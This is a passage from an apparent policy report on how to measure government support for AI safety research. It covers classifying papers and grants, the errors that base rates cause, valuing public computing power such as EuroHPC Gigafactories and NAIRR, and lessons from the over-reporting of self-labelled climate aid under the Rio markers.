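The fall in American articles in the last row is almost certainly not real. The new period drops 2018 and adds 2024, and ETO reports that American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. ETO improved its data on authors' employers between the two editions, which probably explains most of the fall. Combining the editions into one series would therefore wrongly show American safety research shrinking.

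The LessWrong count is newer and uses the narrower definition. For this count, a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. The model labelled 2,328 of them (4.2%) as safety papers. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come that year.

As expected, the narrow definition produces a smaller share than the broad one when the periods are similar. Safety papers made up 0.9% of the conference papers from 2019 to 2023, compared with 2% in ETO's count for 2018 to 2023. The 4.2% figure is higher mainly because it includes three more years of rapid growth. The two counts would differ even with the same definition, because the conferences are a small and selective part of AI research.

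The team published its code and the explanation the language model generated for each label, so individual labels are easy to challenge. It did not report how often human readers agreed with the labels.

Its results also suggest that a spending total covering only safety institutes and specialist funders would miss much of the field. The team checked the 954 safety papers from 2026 against a list of such organisations and found links in only 150. The check probably missed some links, but many of the other papers must come from ordinary university departments and companies, whose public funding would appear under general research grants.

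### Why rare projects are hard to find

Measuring government spending would require a similar search of grants. Suppose a database contains 10,000 AI projects, of which 200 are about safety, and a classifier correctly flags 90% of the safety projects and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety projects | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Other AI projects | 196 | 9,604 | 9,800 |
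| Total | 376 | 9,624 | 10,000 |

The classifier labels 97.8% of all the projects correctly, but only 180 of the 376 it flags as AI safety projects are about safety. If every project costs £1 million, the estimate is £376 million, while the true total is £200 million.

This happens because there are 49 other projects for every safety project, so even a low error rate among them produces many false matches. If 1,000 of the 10,000 projects were about safety, the same classifier would flag 1,080, and 83% of those would be correct. A test on a set with many safety projects, such as ETO's, can therefore make a classifier look more precise than it will be in practice.

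False matches and missed projects partly cancelled out in the earlier example of a search for AI projects, but they would rarely do so here. The false matches would offset the 20 missed safety projects only if the share of other projects flagged by mistake were as low as about 0.2%.

Statisticians can correct the total if they know both error rates:

true number = (number flagged − false-match rate × all projects) ÷ (share found − false-match rate)

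With the figures above, this gives (376 − 0.02 × 10,000) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02) = 200, which is exactly right. But an error of just half a percentage point in the false-match rate would move the estimate by more than a quarter. If a small test had put the rate at 1.5%, the estimate would be 255, and at 2.5% it would be 144.

Reading all 376 flagged projects would be safer. It might take two people about a week and would remove the false matches. Finding the 20 missed projects would take much longer, since a reader could expect to find only one in a random sample of 500 unflagged projects. It would make sense to start with the largest grants, where a single missed project could matter most.

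### A method from aid statistics

PARIS21, a partnership hosted by the OECD that supports statistics in developing countries, has a similar problem when it estimates how much aid goes to official statistics, such as censuses. The OECD's aid database has a code for such work, but many projects with other main aims also collect data. PARIS21's *Data Source* adds that some project descriptions are vague and that about a fifth of projects are described in languages other than English.

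PARIS21 began using a language model in 2025, and its *Identifying Funding towards Statistics* describes the process. The team first collected projects that had the purpose code or whose titles contained a statistical term. It then removed false matches, such as surveys of land mines, using a list of misleading phrases. The remaining projects served as examples of what the model should find.

Training the model also required examples of projects unrelated to statistics, which the database does not label. The team therefore sampled the other projects, assuming that most had no statistical component, and trained a first version of the model. The team then trained a better version using projects that the first had rejected with high confidence.

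The final model gives each description a score between 0 and 1. It gave 0.9996 to a Dutch project to build a database on violence against women, although its training had not specifically covered Dutch. A wildlife project that included a census of lions scored only 0.0015. The team accepted projects that scored above 0.9994, a cut-off it chose partly by reading descriptions near the boundary. It also manually checked the top 5% of projects by funding, and applied the whole method to earlier years to keep the series comparable.

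These last two steps would be especially useful for AI safety, because a few large programmes may account for much of the money and the vocabulary changes quickly. PARIS21's way of reporting accuracy would be less useful. Its *PRESS Methodology Note* evaluates its model with an ROC curve, which compares the share of relevant projects a model finds with the share of other projects it wrongly flags. The curve doesn't reflect how rare relevant projects are, so the classifier in the example above would look excellent, with 90% against 2%, even though most of its matches were wrong.

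AI safety projects would also be harder to find than statistics projects, because grant databases have no purpose code for AI safety. The first examples would have to come from known programmes and project titles. A search for "safety" would return AI projects on road safety and patient safety, and would miss bodies that have dropped the word from their names.

A search that looked first for AI projects and then for safety projects among them would miss some AI safety projects at each stage. If the first stage found 75% of AI safety projects and the second found 90% of those, the search would find about 68% overall.

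### Testing whether people agree

A classifier can't be much more reliable than the people whose judgements it copies. ETO had other researchers label 256 of its articles a second time, and the two sets of labels agreed on 75%. That is lower than it sounds, because two people would often agree by chance. If both marked 31% of the articles as safety at random, they would agree 57% of the time. A common measure called Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

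(75% − 57%) ÷ (100% − 57%) = 42%

On that assumption, ETO's readers got less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

The raw percentage of agreement between readers is almost meaningless for a rare category. If two readers each marked 2% of AI projects at random, they would agree on 96% of them. A useful test would therefore need to include extra projects that readers are likely to disagree on, such as those just above and below the classifier's cut-off, and weight the results to represent the whole database.

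The test would also have to cover decisions that ETO's readers did not have to make. Readers would need to say which of the three definitions each project meets and, for joint work, what share is for safety. They should read the text in its original language and without seeing the classifier's score, which might influence them.

Agreement between readers should also be measured as a share of spending. Suppose two readers label 100 projects worth £100 million in total and disagree on only two. If one of those projects is a £30 million programme, the readers agree on 98% of the projects but on less than 70% of the spending.

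A comparison between countries should use readers from more than one of them. If British readers tend to count borderline British grants as safety and French readers tend to exclude similar French ones, Britain's safety spending will look larger relative to France's than it is. If both groups labelled the same mixture of British and French projects, the results would show how much of the gap comes from differences between the readers.

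## Putting a value on government-supported computing power

Computing time often has no price, whereas a grant has a stated amount. A government may buy a supercomputer years before a safety researcher first uses it, share it among hundreds of projects and charge none of them.

Governments provide computing power in three main ways. They can buy a machine and pay to run it. They can rent time on a machine that a company owns. Or they can grant free hours on a machine they have already bought or rented, which adds little to their costs beyond electricity.

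Anyone adding up announcements can easily count the same compute twice. If a state buys a cluster (a large group of computers that work as one) and later gives universities €5 million worth of time on it, adding the two overstates the total. The same happens when a ministry gives a laboratory a cash grant and the laboratory spends it at a state-owned supercomputing centre whose full costs are already in the total.

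### One cluster under three rules

Suppose a government pays €200 million for a cluster of 4,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI computing. The cluster lasts five years and costs €15 million a year to run. It is in use 80% of the time, and 6% of the hours used go to AI safety research.

One rule spreads the purchase evenly over the cluster's life and adds the running costs:

(€200 million ÷ 5 + €15 million) × 6% = €3.3 million a year

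Another counts the whole purchase in the year the government makes it:

(€200 million + €15 million) × 6% = €12.9 million in the first year

A third ignores what the government paid and prices the hours as if the researchers had rented them. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so users consume about 28 million accelerator-hours, of which safety researchers use about 1.7 million. At an illustrative price of €3 an hour:

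4,000 × 8,760 × 80% × 6% × €3 = about €5.0 million a year

| Rule | First year | Each later year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | €3.3 million | €3.3 million | €16.5 million |
| Whole purchase in the first year | €12.9 million | €0.9 million | €16.5 million |
| Rental price | €5.0 million | €5.0 million | €25.2 million |

The yearly cost is the best of the three for comparing governments, because it rises and falls with the compute available to researchers. Counting the whole purchase at once is better for checking whether a government kept a promise to buy a machine, since the figure should match a payment in its accounts. But it would make this government appear to lead in AI safety one year and lag the next, even though its researchers used the same number of hours in both. It also requires guessing in the first year what share of the cluster's hours will go to safety.

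The rental price is useful for comparing free hours with a cash grant that a researcher could spend on cloud computing, or for comparing a country that builds clusters with one that rents them. Its weakness is that the estimate changes with rental prices, even if the government changes nothing. If the price fell from €3 to €2, the estimate would drop from €5.0 million to €3.4 million.

The yearly cost also depends on assumptions, especially about how long the chips stay useful. If the government replaced the cluster after three years, the safety share would cost €4.9 million a year, almost the same as the rental estimate. Interest matters less. A government that borrowed the €200 million at 5% and repaid it in five equal instalments would pay €46 million a year instead of €40 million, raising the safety share to €3.7 million.

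Idle time is easier to overlook. Because a fifth of the cluster's hours go unused, safety researchers use 6% of the busy hours but only 4.8% of the full capacity. Applying the lower share to the yearly cost gives €2.6 million, but does not assign the cost of the idle hours to any research field. Two countries that report "the share of compute used for safety" could differ by this much, without either making a mistake, if one measures it against busy hours and the other against full capacity.

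### What the European Union builds

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the EU's supercomputing body, supports compute in all three ways. By July 2026 it had deployed 12 supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). It was also overseeing the creation of 19 AI Factories and 13 smaller regional access points called antennas. AI Factories combine supercomputers suited to AI with support for their users.

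The number of AI Factories is a poor measure of the amount of compute. The most powerful, at the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany, has the capacity of around 24,000 Nvidia H100s, an accelerator that Europe uses as a common unit. At the smaller end, EuroHPC JU invited bids in 2026 for a supercomputer for the Dutch AI Factory, at an estimated total of €64.1 million. That sum covers the machine and its maintenance, so an analyst who treated it all as the purchase price and then added running costs would count the maintenance twice.

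Warso and Keseru note that EuroHPC JU's published accounts record its yearly commitments, its payments and the money still owed. The accounts are therefore a better source for the EU's contribution than announcements. But estimating safety spending also requires data on how many computing hours each user received, and the accounts only show which machines and programmes the money went to.

### Gigafactories and the purchase of access

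The AI Gigafactories will be much larger, and the EU plans to buy time on them instead of buying the machines. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) lets the EU pay up to 17% of the capital cost of a Gigafactory's computing equipment, or buy access time of equivalent value. Participating countries must at least match the EU's money. If the equipment cost €2 billion, the EU could contribute at most €340 million, and the participating countries would have to contribute at least as much. The companies behind the project would pay the rest, plus the costs of the building and of operating the Gigafactory.

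EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) seeks up to seven sites of two sizes. Each site would open with part of its capacity and expand later.

| | Four medium sites | Three large sites | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum capacity per site at opening, in H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 | |
| EU money available now | €400 million | €600 million | €1 billion |
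| Minimum capacity per site after expansion, in H100-equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 | |
| Further EU money, if the next budget allows | Up to €1.6 billion | Up to €2.4 billion | Up to €4 billion |

Open Future's *Steering AI Investment* gives a headline figure of €30 billion for the whole scheme. This is close to the sum of the other figures, which are up to €5 billion from the EU, up to €5 billion from member states, and more than €20 billion that EuroHPC JU expects from private investors. Only the first €1 billion from the EU is available under the current budget, which ends in 2027.

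Even this €1 billion has not reached the commitment stage, because no one has yet won a contract. In November 2026 EuroHPC JU gave bidders for the medium sites until February 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures and promise their share. Bids for the large sites are due in December 2026. After signing, the winners have up to 18 months to open their sites, and the public buyers then pay in instalments over five years. If a contract is signed in June 2027, payments might not start until December 2028 and would then run until December 2033.

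The EU can contribute more than its €4.12 billion ceiling for EuroHPC JU, which covers older projects as well as Gigafactories, because the regulation allows extra money from the same EU programmes and doesn't count it towards the maximum. Another clause counts the EU's earlier support for an AI Factory towards the 17% if the factory grows into a Gigafactory, so the same money could appear in the totals for both schemes.

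Buying access makes the yearly accounts simpler, because the payments already spread the cost over the years of use, but it makes comparisons with a purchased machine harder. A company that is paid over five years has to finance the equipment in the meantime and will charge for doing so. EuroHPC JU said in guidance published before the call that it would adjust for this by including the project's cost of capital. At that point, bidders were still going to have a choice between the two models. At an illustrative 8%, five yearly payments of €25 million are equivalent to €100 million upfront, so a government that bought access would appear to spend €125 million, a quarter more than one that bought the machine, for the same support.

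How much compute the money buys will depend on the bids. EuroHPC JU asks for a price per hour for each type of chip and adjusts the prices for the chips' performance, so that a bid with slow, cheap chips does not automatically win. For one large site, the EU and member states together would pay at least €400 million in the first phase. At €3 per H100-equivalent hour, €400 million would buy about 133 million hours, or roughly 3,000 H100s running non-stop for five years. At €1.50, it would buy twice as many hours. Reporting both the euros and the hours would show how much compute the money bought and whether the price was too high.

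These prices will also cover more than chip use. At the large sites, 60% of the initial access time is for platforms on which developers build and train models. The other 40% is for ready-made AI services, such as translation, and for tools that keep models within safety rules and help users comply with the AI Act. Some of this spending arguably improves AI safety, but the hourly price combines it with everything else.

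Countries can also lend time on their machines to EuroHPC JU. The regulation does not count the loan as a contribution in kind, which seems sensible for a spending total, since the country has already counted the cost of the machine. A comparison of support for safety research, however, would ideally credit the hours to the country that paid for them, even when a researcher elsewhere uses them.

### Free hours and company gifts

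The United States relies more on gifts. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024, gives researchers and teachers access to computers, data and AI models. NSF, which leads NAIRR, says the programme has supported more than 600 research projects and 6,000 students, with help from 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies and other outside partners. NSF is now setting up a centre to run NAIRR as a permanent service.

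The gifts from outside partners come in units that do not add up.

| Donor | Gift to the pilot |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million of support, including computing worth $24 million |
| Microsoft | $20 million of cloud computing credits |
| Voltage Park | One million hours on H100s |
| Amazon Web Services | Credits for at least 20 research projects |
| Cerebras | Up to four exaflops of AI compute |
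| OpenAI | Up to $1 million of credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and social effects, and up to $250,000 for colleges that mainly serve minority students |

Only seven of the 28 partners gave a dollar value, and their gifts add up to about $57 million at most. Voltage Park's hours would be worth $3 million at an illustrative $3 each. The Cerebras gift can't be converted to dollars because it is given in exaflops, which measure how fast a machine calculates, and the price depends on how long researchers may use it. The dollar values donors gave may be far above their costs if they have spare capacity, since they presumably use their normal prices.

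A total of government-supported spending should exclude the donated hours or list them on a separate line, as TOSSD does with private money. The American government helps decide who receives the hours, but the companies bear the cost. The Department of Energy, by contrast, offered time on Summit, a supercomputer it had already paid for, so the cost belongs in the total once, under either the department or NAIRR.

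OpenAI's $1 million is the only amount in the list described as supporting AI safety research, and it also covers studies of AI's social effects. It makes up less than 2% of the $57 million. The share for safety may be higher, because researchers can also use general credits for safety work.

A promise of access to computing power is hard to value. When the British government launched its AI safety institute in November 2023, it promised the institute priority use of the AI Research Resource, then a £300 million national network of supercomputers. This put the institute ahead of other users in the queue but did not specify how many hours it would get. If the institute used 1% of the network's lifetime capacity, its share of the purchase cost would be £3 million, and if it used 10%, £30 million. In either case, counting the full £300 million would overstate Britain's safety spending.

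### Whether the records show what the hours were for

The obvious source for the 6% in the worked example is the records of who received computing time. A supercomputer's scheduling software typically logs the account behind each job, the number of chips it used and how long it ran, but not whether the job tested a model for dangerous abilities or made the model better at coding. An analyst would have to link each account to a project and then judge from the project's description whether it counts as safety work.

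NAIRR publishes enough information for the second half of this task. Under the NAIRR Pilot's *Call Instructions*, it posts every supported project's title and summary online, with the lead researcher's name and institution. Researchers must also submit short progress updates and a final report. A couple of readers could classify 600 summaries in a few weeks, using the same definitions and tests of agreement as for grants.

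The instructions do not list the hours used among the details to be posted, and counting projects instead could be badly misleading. In a hypothetical group of ten projects, nine test the safety of existing models and use 2,000 GPU-hours each (GPUs are the most common type of accelerator). The tenth trains a large scientific model and uses 100,000. Safety accounts for 90% of the projects but only 15% of the hours. Counting projects will often overstate safety's share, because testing a model usually takes much less compute than training one.

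Records are a better guide than a funding call's title to how much computing time went to safety research. NAIRR's first call sought projects on "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", and NSF and the Department of Energy chose 35, according to MeriTalk. SDSC (2024), the supercomputing centre at the University of California, San Diego, reported that the first round included work on the safety of language models and on privacy, as well as research in specific fields that use AI. Counting every hour from that call as safety research would therefore probably overstate the total.

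Europe will collect better data on the Gigafactories. Every January, each operator must send EuroHPC JU's governing board an audit report and data on how the EU's access time was used. The board must also check whether different types of user get a fair share. However, the type of user is a poor guide to what the time is used for, since a university may study AI safety, protein folding or advertising. The access rules reserve time for EU-funded research and allow special terms for projects related to security, but they set no share for AI safety.

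The cheapest fix would be to ask on the application form whether safety is the project's main aim, a secondary aim or not an aim. The centre could then add up the hours under each answer. Applicants might exaggerate if they thought safety projects had a better chance of approval, so someone would need to compare a sample of answers with the final reports. Some users, such as institutes testing unreleased models, could not publish a project summary, but the centre could still include their hours in a yearly total.

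### What an outsider can see

Computing power is more visible than most research spending because it requires buildings, chips and a lot of electricity, but attempts to measure it by country are recent. In 2023 the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* reported that no country had data on its national AI computing capacity.

The OECD's later work counts cloud regions, the physical hubs where large cloud companies keep their machines. Lehdonvirta and colleagues' *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (2025) uses public information to find these hubs, identify their AI chips and group countries by what is available in each. The OECD lists the chips it classifies, from Nvidia's recent B300 to the much older Tesla M60. The method is practical for comparing many countries because it needs no confidential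 data from governments or companies.

Its results are weak evidence of government support, though. "Public cloud" means that any customer can rent the machines, not that the state owns them. An American company's hub in a country would count even if the government had paid nothing, while a state-owned supercomputer reserved for researchers would not. The method also counts hubs instead of chips, so it can show that AI computing is available in a country but not how much.

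Procurement notices are a good first source for a specific government project. They list the buyer, describe the machine and often give an estimated price, and a later notice usually lists the winning bidder. A researcher can then check satellite images for a new building, cooling equipment and connections to the power grid. If nothing has been built two years after the announcement, the government should explain why.

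A site's power capacity gives a rough idea of how many chips it holds. After expansion, a large Gigafactory must normally be able to supply at least 150 megawatts to its computing equipment. EuroHPC JU's planning figures for the two sizes and phases range from 0.5 to 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, partly because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. A 150-megawatt site could therefore have the capacity of between about 94,000 and 300,000 H100s. An estimate this rough can reveal a site with a tenth of its promised capacity, but not one that is 20% short.

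An inspector inside the building can measure capacity much more accurately by counting the chips and running a standard speed test. EuroHPC JU will require each Gigafactory to pass a technical audit before it opens and another after it expands. These audits would settle most doubts about capacity if EuroHPC JU published the results.

Inspecting the machines cannot show who paid for them. A Gigafactory in which the EU bought the maximum share of access would look the same from above as one built entirely with private money, and only contracts and payment records could distinguish them. A chip running a safety test also looks the same as one training a chatbot. An outsider might confirm that the cluster in the worked example has 4,000 accelerators and draws enough power to keep them busy, but could not check whether safety researchers used 6% of its hours or none.

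## Self-labelled spending and the record of climate aid

When outsiders can't see what public money pays for, they depend on the label the government gives it. Climate aid is the best-documented example of governments labelling their own spending by its aim when people disagree about what counts towards that aim.

In 2009 rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help poorer countries cut their emissions (mitigation) and cope with a changing climate (adaptation). They never agreed on what counts towards the sum. *COP29* (Gabbatiss, Deleja-Hotko and colleagues, 2024) explains that governments set their own rules and that, by the OECD's count, they first kept the promise in 2022, two years late. By 2024 the total reached $136.7 billion, according to the Indian magazine Down To Earth, although the OECD had to estimate one donor's bilateral figures. The next goal, agreed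 in Baku in 2024, is at least $300 billion a year by 2035 (Climate Funds Update, 2026).

Some disputes about these totals concern loans and timing. Loans made up 67% of public climate finance in 2024, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026). The charity Oxfam counts loans mainly by their grant equivalent, and puts the 2022 total at only $28 billion to $35 billion. Gabbatiss and colleagues also cite an analysis of $616 billion in climate-related aid that donors had committed since 2013. Donors had not yet paid out $228 billion of it, and payment data were missing for another $69 billion. The dispute most relevant to AI safety is about whether the labelled projects have much to do with climate.

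### From a score to a sum of money

Most donors identify climate aid using the Rio markers, labels that the OECD's Development Assistance Committee introduced in 1998. The name refers to three UN conventions, on climate change, biodiversity and desertification. The committee added a marker for climate adaptation in 2009. Each aid project gets a score for each aim.

| Score | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
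| 2 | Principal | The donor would not have funded the project without this aim |
| 1 | Significant | The project has another main aim, but the donor designed or adjusted it to serve this one too |
| 0 | Not targeted | Officials checked the project and found no such aim |
| Blank | Unscreened | Nobody checked |

A project's documents must explicitly state a climate aim for it to score 1 or 2. A road redesigned to do less damage to a forest should therefore score 0 unless helping the climate is one of its stated aims.

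Development Initiatives' *Climate finance*, based partly on interviews with officials, describes how a score becomes a sum of money:

1. The official who designs the project usually proposes the score.
2. A quality team checks some or all of the projects, in most countries knowing what the official proposed. If the two disagree, they discuss it, and countries differ on who has the final word.
3. The government sends its scores to the OECD, whose staff can point out mistakes but cannot correct them.
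4. The government multiplies the value of each project by a percentage that depends on the score, and reports the result to the UN.

In a 2022 OECD survey, 18 of 23 countries said they based their UN reports on the markers. Nearly all count 100% of a principal project, although Switzerland counts 85%. They differ much more on significant projects. Most say they count between 30% and 50%, and the most common figure is 40%. Because the percentages vary, the OECD surveys them regularly, most recently in *Results of the survey on the coefficients* (2024).

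Suppose a donor commits €10 million to a farming project in a dry region. Most of the money pays for roads and grain stores, and €2 million pays for drought-tolerant seeds. The amount the donor reports as climate finance depends on its counting rule and on whether its officials score the project 1 or 2.

| National rule | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of significant projects, 100% of principal ones | €4 million | €10 million |
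| 100% of both, as Japan has done with its climate loans | €10 million | €10 million |
| Only the parts that serve the climate, as Britain does | €2 million | €2 million |

The British method looks the most accurate here, and it can work well when a project has separate parts. One British project on urban poverty in Bangladesh had five parts. Britain counted two in full and three not at all, so it reported 48% of that year's spending as climate finance. But this method takes more work, and outsiders can't check the result unless the government publishes the share. A government can also easily add small shares of many existing projects to its total.

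A fixed percentage can give the right total even when it is wrong for every project. If a second €10 million project spent €6 million on the climate, counting 40% of each would give €8 million, which is what the two projects spent together. This works only if 40% is the true average. Officials told Development Initiatives that they chose their percentages as "a reasonable approximation" or to align with other donors, and countries rarely revise them.

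Fixed percentages also make a score of 1 very valuable to donors. Raising a €10 million project's score from 0 to 1 adds €4 million to the donor's reported climate finance, and a few sentences about drought in the project documents may be enough to justify the higher score.

### What happened when others re-read the projects

Several teams have checked donors' scores, and all found substantial errors. Their estimates vary widely, partly because they had access to different documents and applied different standards.

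In the most thorough check by hand, *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised* (2017), Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues read the title and description of all 5,200 projects that donors had marked as adaptation for 2012 and rescored them under the OECD's rules. They left out the United States because it had not marked any projects that year.

| | Donors' scores | Re-check |
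|---|---|---|
| Principal | 1,393 projects, $2.7 billion | 874 projects, $1.2 billion |
| Significant | 3,807 projects, $7.4 billion | 443 projects, $1.15 billion |
| Not explicitly adaptation | None | 3,444 projects |
| Too little information | None | 439 projects |

The re-check confirmed only $2.35 billion of the $10.1 billion that donors had claimed. The doubtful projects included the redevelopment of a resort on the Pacific island of Niue. The team scored each project once, so it could not measure how often two readers would have agreed. It also checked only projects that donors had marked, so it could find false labels but not adaptation projects that donors had missed.

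Hattle (2021), in *Climate Adaptation Finance*, examined a smaller sample more closely. Researchers in six countries studied 112 projects from 2013 to 2017 for the aid charity CARE, using project documents and their own observations. Donors had reported $6.2 billion of adaptation finance for these projects, and the researchers judged that $2.6 billion of it, or 42%, was over-reported. They also found $0.2 billion that donors should have reported but had not, so the net overstatement was 39%.

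Some of CARE's examples, such as a bridge to relieve traffic in Hanoi, would fail almost any definition of adaptation. Whether others qualify depends on the standard. CARE counted only the extra cost of adapting to climate change, which is the development banks' own rule but is stricter than the Rio markers. It also applied its 42% overstatement estimate to all adaptation finance in 2018, which reduced the total from $16.8 billion to $9.7 billion. The lower total is a rough guide at best, because the sample deliberately included the ten largest projects in each country, and smaller projects may have different errors.

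Toetzke, Stünzi and Egli (2022), in *Consistent and Replicable Estimation of Bilateral Climate Finance*, classified 1,500 projects by hand, trained a language model on them, and applied it to 2.7 million aid projects from 2000 to 2019. The model identified 82,023 climate projects, worth $80 billion. It also covered projects that donors had not marked as climate-related, so it could find ones they had missed.

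Climate Change AI's *Using Machine Learning to Track International Climate Finance* (2022) reports that the model's total for 2016 to 2019 was 64% lower than the full value of all projects that donors had scored 1 or 2. Egli's *COP27* (2022) reports that the model's total was only about 40% lower than what donors officially communicated. The two figures would be consistent if donors communicated about 60% of the full value, which is plausible because most of them count only part of a significant project. The 40% gap would then be the fairer measure of how much donors overstated their climate finance, and the 64% gap would show how misleading it is to count all scored projects in full.

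On average, the model classified 68% of principal projects as being about climate, but the share was around 90% for Canada and Portugal, below 40% for France and Ireland, and 19% for Japan. France and Japan together provided nearly half of bilateral climate finance between 2017 and 2020, so doubts about their labels affect the total far more than doubts about Portugal's.

### How much depends on thin descriptions

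Project descriptions in the OECD's database can be very short, and donors' staff may know things about a project that the description leaves out. *Estimating Overreporting in the Creditor Reporting System on Climate Adaptation Finance* (Borst, Wencker and Niekler, 2023) reports that the median description from Japan has 78 characters, compared with 315 for the other four large donors. France reused many of its descriptions, including one that covered 36 projects in 2014. It scored half of those projects 1 and the other half 2, so any method that relied on the description alone would have disagreed with at least half of the scores.

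Borst and colleagues estimated how much difference fuller information makes. They trained a model on the scores that Weikmans and colleagues had assigned from short descriptions, and applied it to 46,280 projects that the five largest donors had marked as adaptation between 2010 and 2019. The model gave 75% of them a lower score than the donors had.

They then ran the same model on the projects in CARE's study, whose assessors had seen more detailed information. The model judged 54% of those scores too high, but the assessors objected to only 22%. The assessors therefore found about 0.4 times as many errors as the model. Borst and colleagues' own calculation, which allows for the small sample, gives a factor of 0.43:

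75% × 0.43 = about 32%

Their range for the corrected figure is 20% to 48%. It is wide because CARE's sample was small, and it relies on the assumption that the model overstates errors elsewhere about as much as it did in CARE's six countries. Even so, it suggests that missing information may account for more than half of the apparent errors in checks based on short descriptions, and that a substantial problem remains even with better information. The 32% is a share of projects and CARE's 42% is a share of money, so the two need not match.

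Governments' own reviewers, who can usually see the full files, have found similar problems. In Denmark, reviewers disagreed with more than half of the markers on project commitments from 2016 to 2018, including cases where a project should have had a climate marker but did not. They also found that Denmark had followed the OECD's guidance. In 2022 the European Court of Auditors examined climate spending in the EU's 2014–2020 budget, which used a method based on the Rio markers, and concluded that it was "not as high as reported". Development Initiatives notes that the percentages for nine of the 24 research projects the auditors examined were unreasonable, because the projects had a weaker link to climate action than claimed. This case is particularly relevant to AI safety because it concerns research grants rather than aid.

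Journalists have looked for the worst cases instead of estimating an average. In 2023 Reuters reviewed about 10% of countries' submissions to the UN and found $3 billion for programmes that did little or nothing about climate change. The true amount is probably higher, but multiplying by ten would be fair only if the submissions Reuters reviewed were typical. Gabbatiss and colleagues found that at least $6.5 billion of the aid with a climate marker from 2012 to 2021 was for projects involving coal, oil and gas. Some donors defend such projects because a more efficient power station can reduce emissions.

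Newer research has not settled the matter. In *Cracking the Code*, Beaucoral sorted aid descriptions into 406 topics and found that the markers may overestimate or misclassify climate aid. In *The Distorting Effects of Bilateral Climate Finance for Mitigation on ODA*, Hos and Guillaumont Jeanneney (2025) estimated aid for mitigation at about $30 billion a year in 2022–2023, or 20% of the aid that donors can allocate to specific purposes. Their estimate uses donors' own reports, so any errors in those reports would affect it.

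### Vague rules, new labels and new projects

The share of bilateral aid with a climate marker has risen from 7% to 27% since 2009, according to Development Initiatives. Most of the growth came from projects marked "significant", the category where officials have the most discretion. Some of the growth reflects real changes in what donors fund, but vague rules and the relabelling of old projects also contributed.

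Core funding for the International Union for Conservation of Nature shows how vague the rules are. The union's donors were all supporting the same work, but between 2013 and 2016 Sweden scored its contributions 2 for adaptation, Denmark scored them 1 and Japan scored them 0. If each had paid €10 million and followed the common rule of counting 40% of funding scored 1, Sweden would have reported €10 million for adaptation, Denmark €4 million and Japan nothing.

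Vague rules explain why donors differ, but they would not make the total rise unless officials also began to interpret them more loosely. Some errors look like honest confusion. More than half of the projects that Weikmans and colleagues questioned were environmental projects with no adaptation component, and officials can easily mistake environmental work for adaptation. But an earlier study by Axel and Katharina Michaelowa found more over-labelling where governments faced more political pressure on climate, for example from green parties in parliament, a pattern that confusion alone would not explain.

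Relabelling is easiest to see in projects whose score changed partway through. The Center for Global Development's *Coming Out in the Greenwash* (2020) describes a railway in Bangkok that Japan helped fund. The project's description stayed the same, but Japan marked almost none of the $548 million it paid out from 2010 to 2012 as mitigation, and all of the $965 million it paid out from 2016 to 2018.

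| | 2010–2012 | 2016–2018 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money paid out | $548 million | $965 million | $417 million |
| Money marked as mitigation | Almost none | $965 million | About $965 million |

More than half of the apparent increase in climate finance therefore came from the new label. The railway probably reduces emissions, so the later label may well be right. If so, the early figures were too low and the growth was still exaggerated.

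Donors' failure to screen older projects had the same effect on a larger scale. They left $37.4 billion of aid unscreened in 2009, including a project to plant trees for renewable energy in Rwanda, but only $4 billion in 2021. Development Initiatives, counting 40% of spending on significant projects, estimates that climate aid grew fivefold between 2009 and 2022, from $4.5 billion to $22.4 billion. If the unscreened aid had contained the same mix of projects as the rest, the growth would have been less than threefold, from $8.9 billion to $24.1 billion.

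The same organisation trained a machine-learning model on the British foreign ministry's project labels for 2022 and applied it to earlier years, to see what would have happened if the ministry had labelled its projects consistently. Official figures showed a 34% rise in climate finance since 2016, but the rise was only 7% under the 2022 approach. Britain loosened its accounting rules in 2023, which added £1.7 billion to its projected climate finance without any new money.

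Changes in the projects themselves are harder to measure. Britain's development bank, then called CDC, moved towards solar and wind power in the 2010s and promised in 2014 to consider climate change in every investment. The share of its investments labelled as climate-related went from zero before 2015 to 100% in 2018. Its investments did change, but the labels probably understated its climate work before 2015 and overstated it afterwards.

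The Center for Global Development also looked for signs of real change across all bilateral aid. The share marked as mitigation rose from 7.8% in 2010 to 13.2% in 2018, but there was no rise in the share going to clearly relevant activities, such as solar power, or in the share with words like "climate" or "renewable" in the description. This is good evidence that donors did not switch to new kinds of projects. It is weaker evidence that nothing changed, because a donor that added efficient lighting to a new hospital would have helped the climate without affecting either measure.

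### What the markers were built to do

Defenders of the markers argue that critics judge them against a purpose they were never designed for. The committee created them 11 years before the $100 billion promise, to show how far aid projects took the environment into account. Attaching one label to a whole project makes sense for that purpose. Problems arose when governments needed to count money towards a pledge and had no agreed definition to use.

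The OECD's own guidance weakens this defence. In a handbook, the OECD told officials that the markers "help to measure and report on climate finance" (OECD, 2011). In a later proposal, it described the markers as "descriptive rather than quantitative", but said they allowed an approximate count of the money. Its newest handbook still has a section on using them for reports to the UN conventions (OECD, 2025).

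The defence explains why €10 million is a poor estimate of the farming project's climate spending, but it does not explain why a bridge for Hanoi's traffic had an adaptation label, or why three donors gave the same organisation three different scores.

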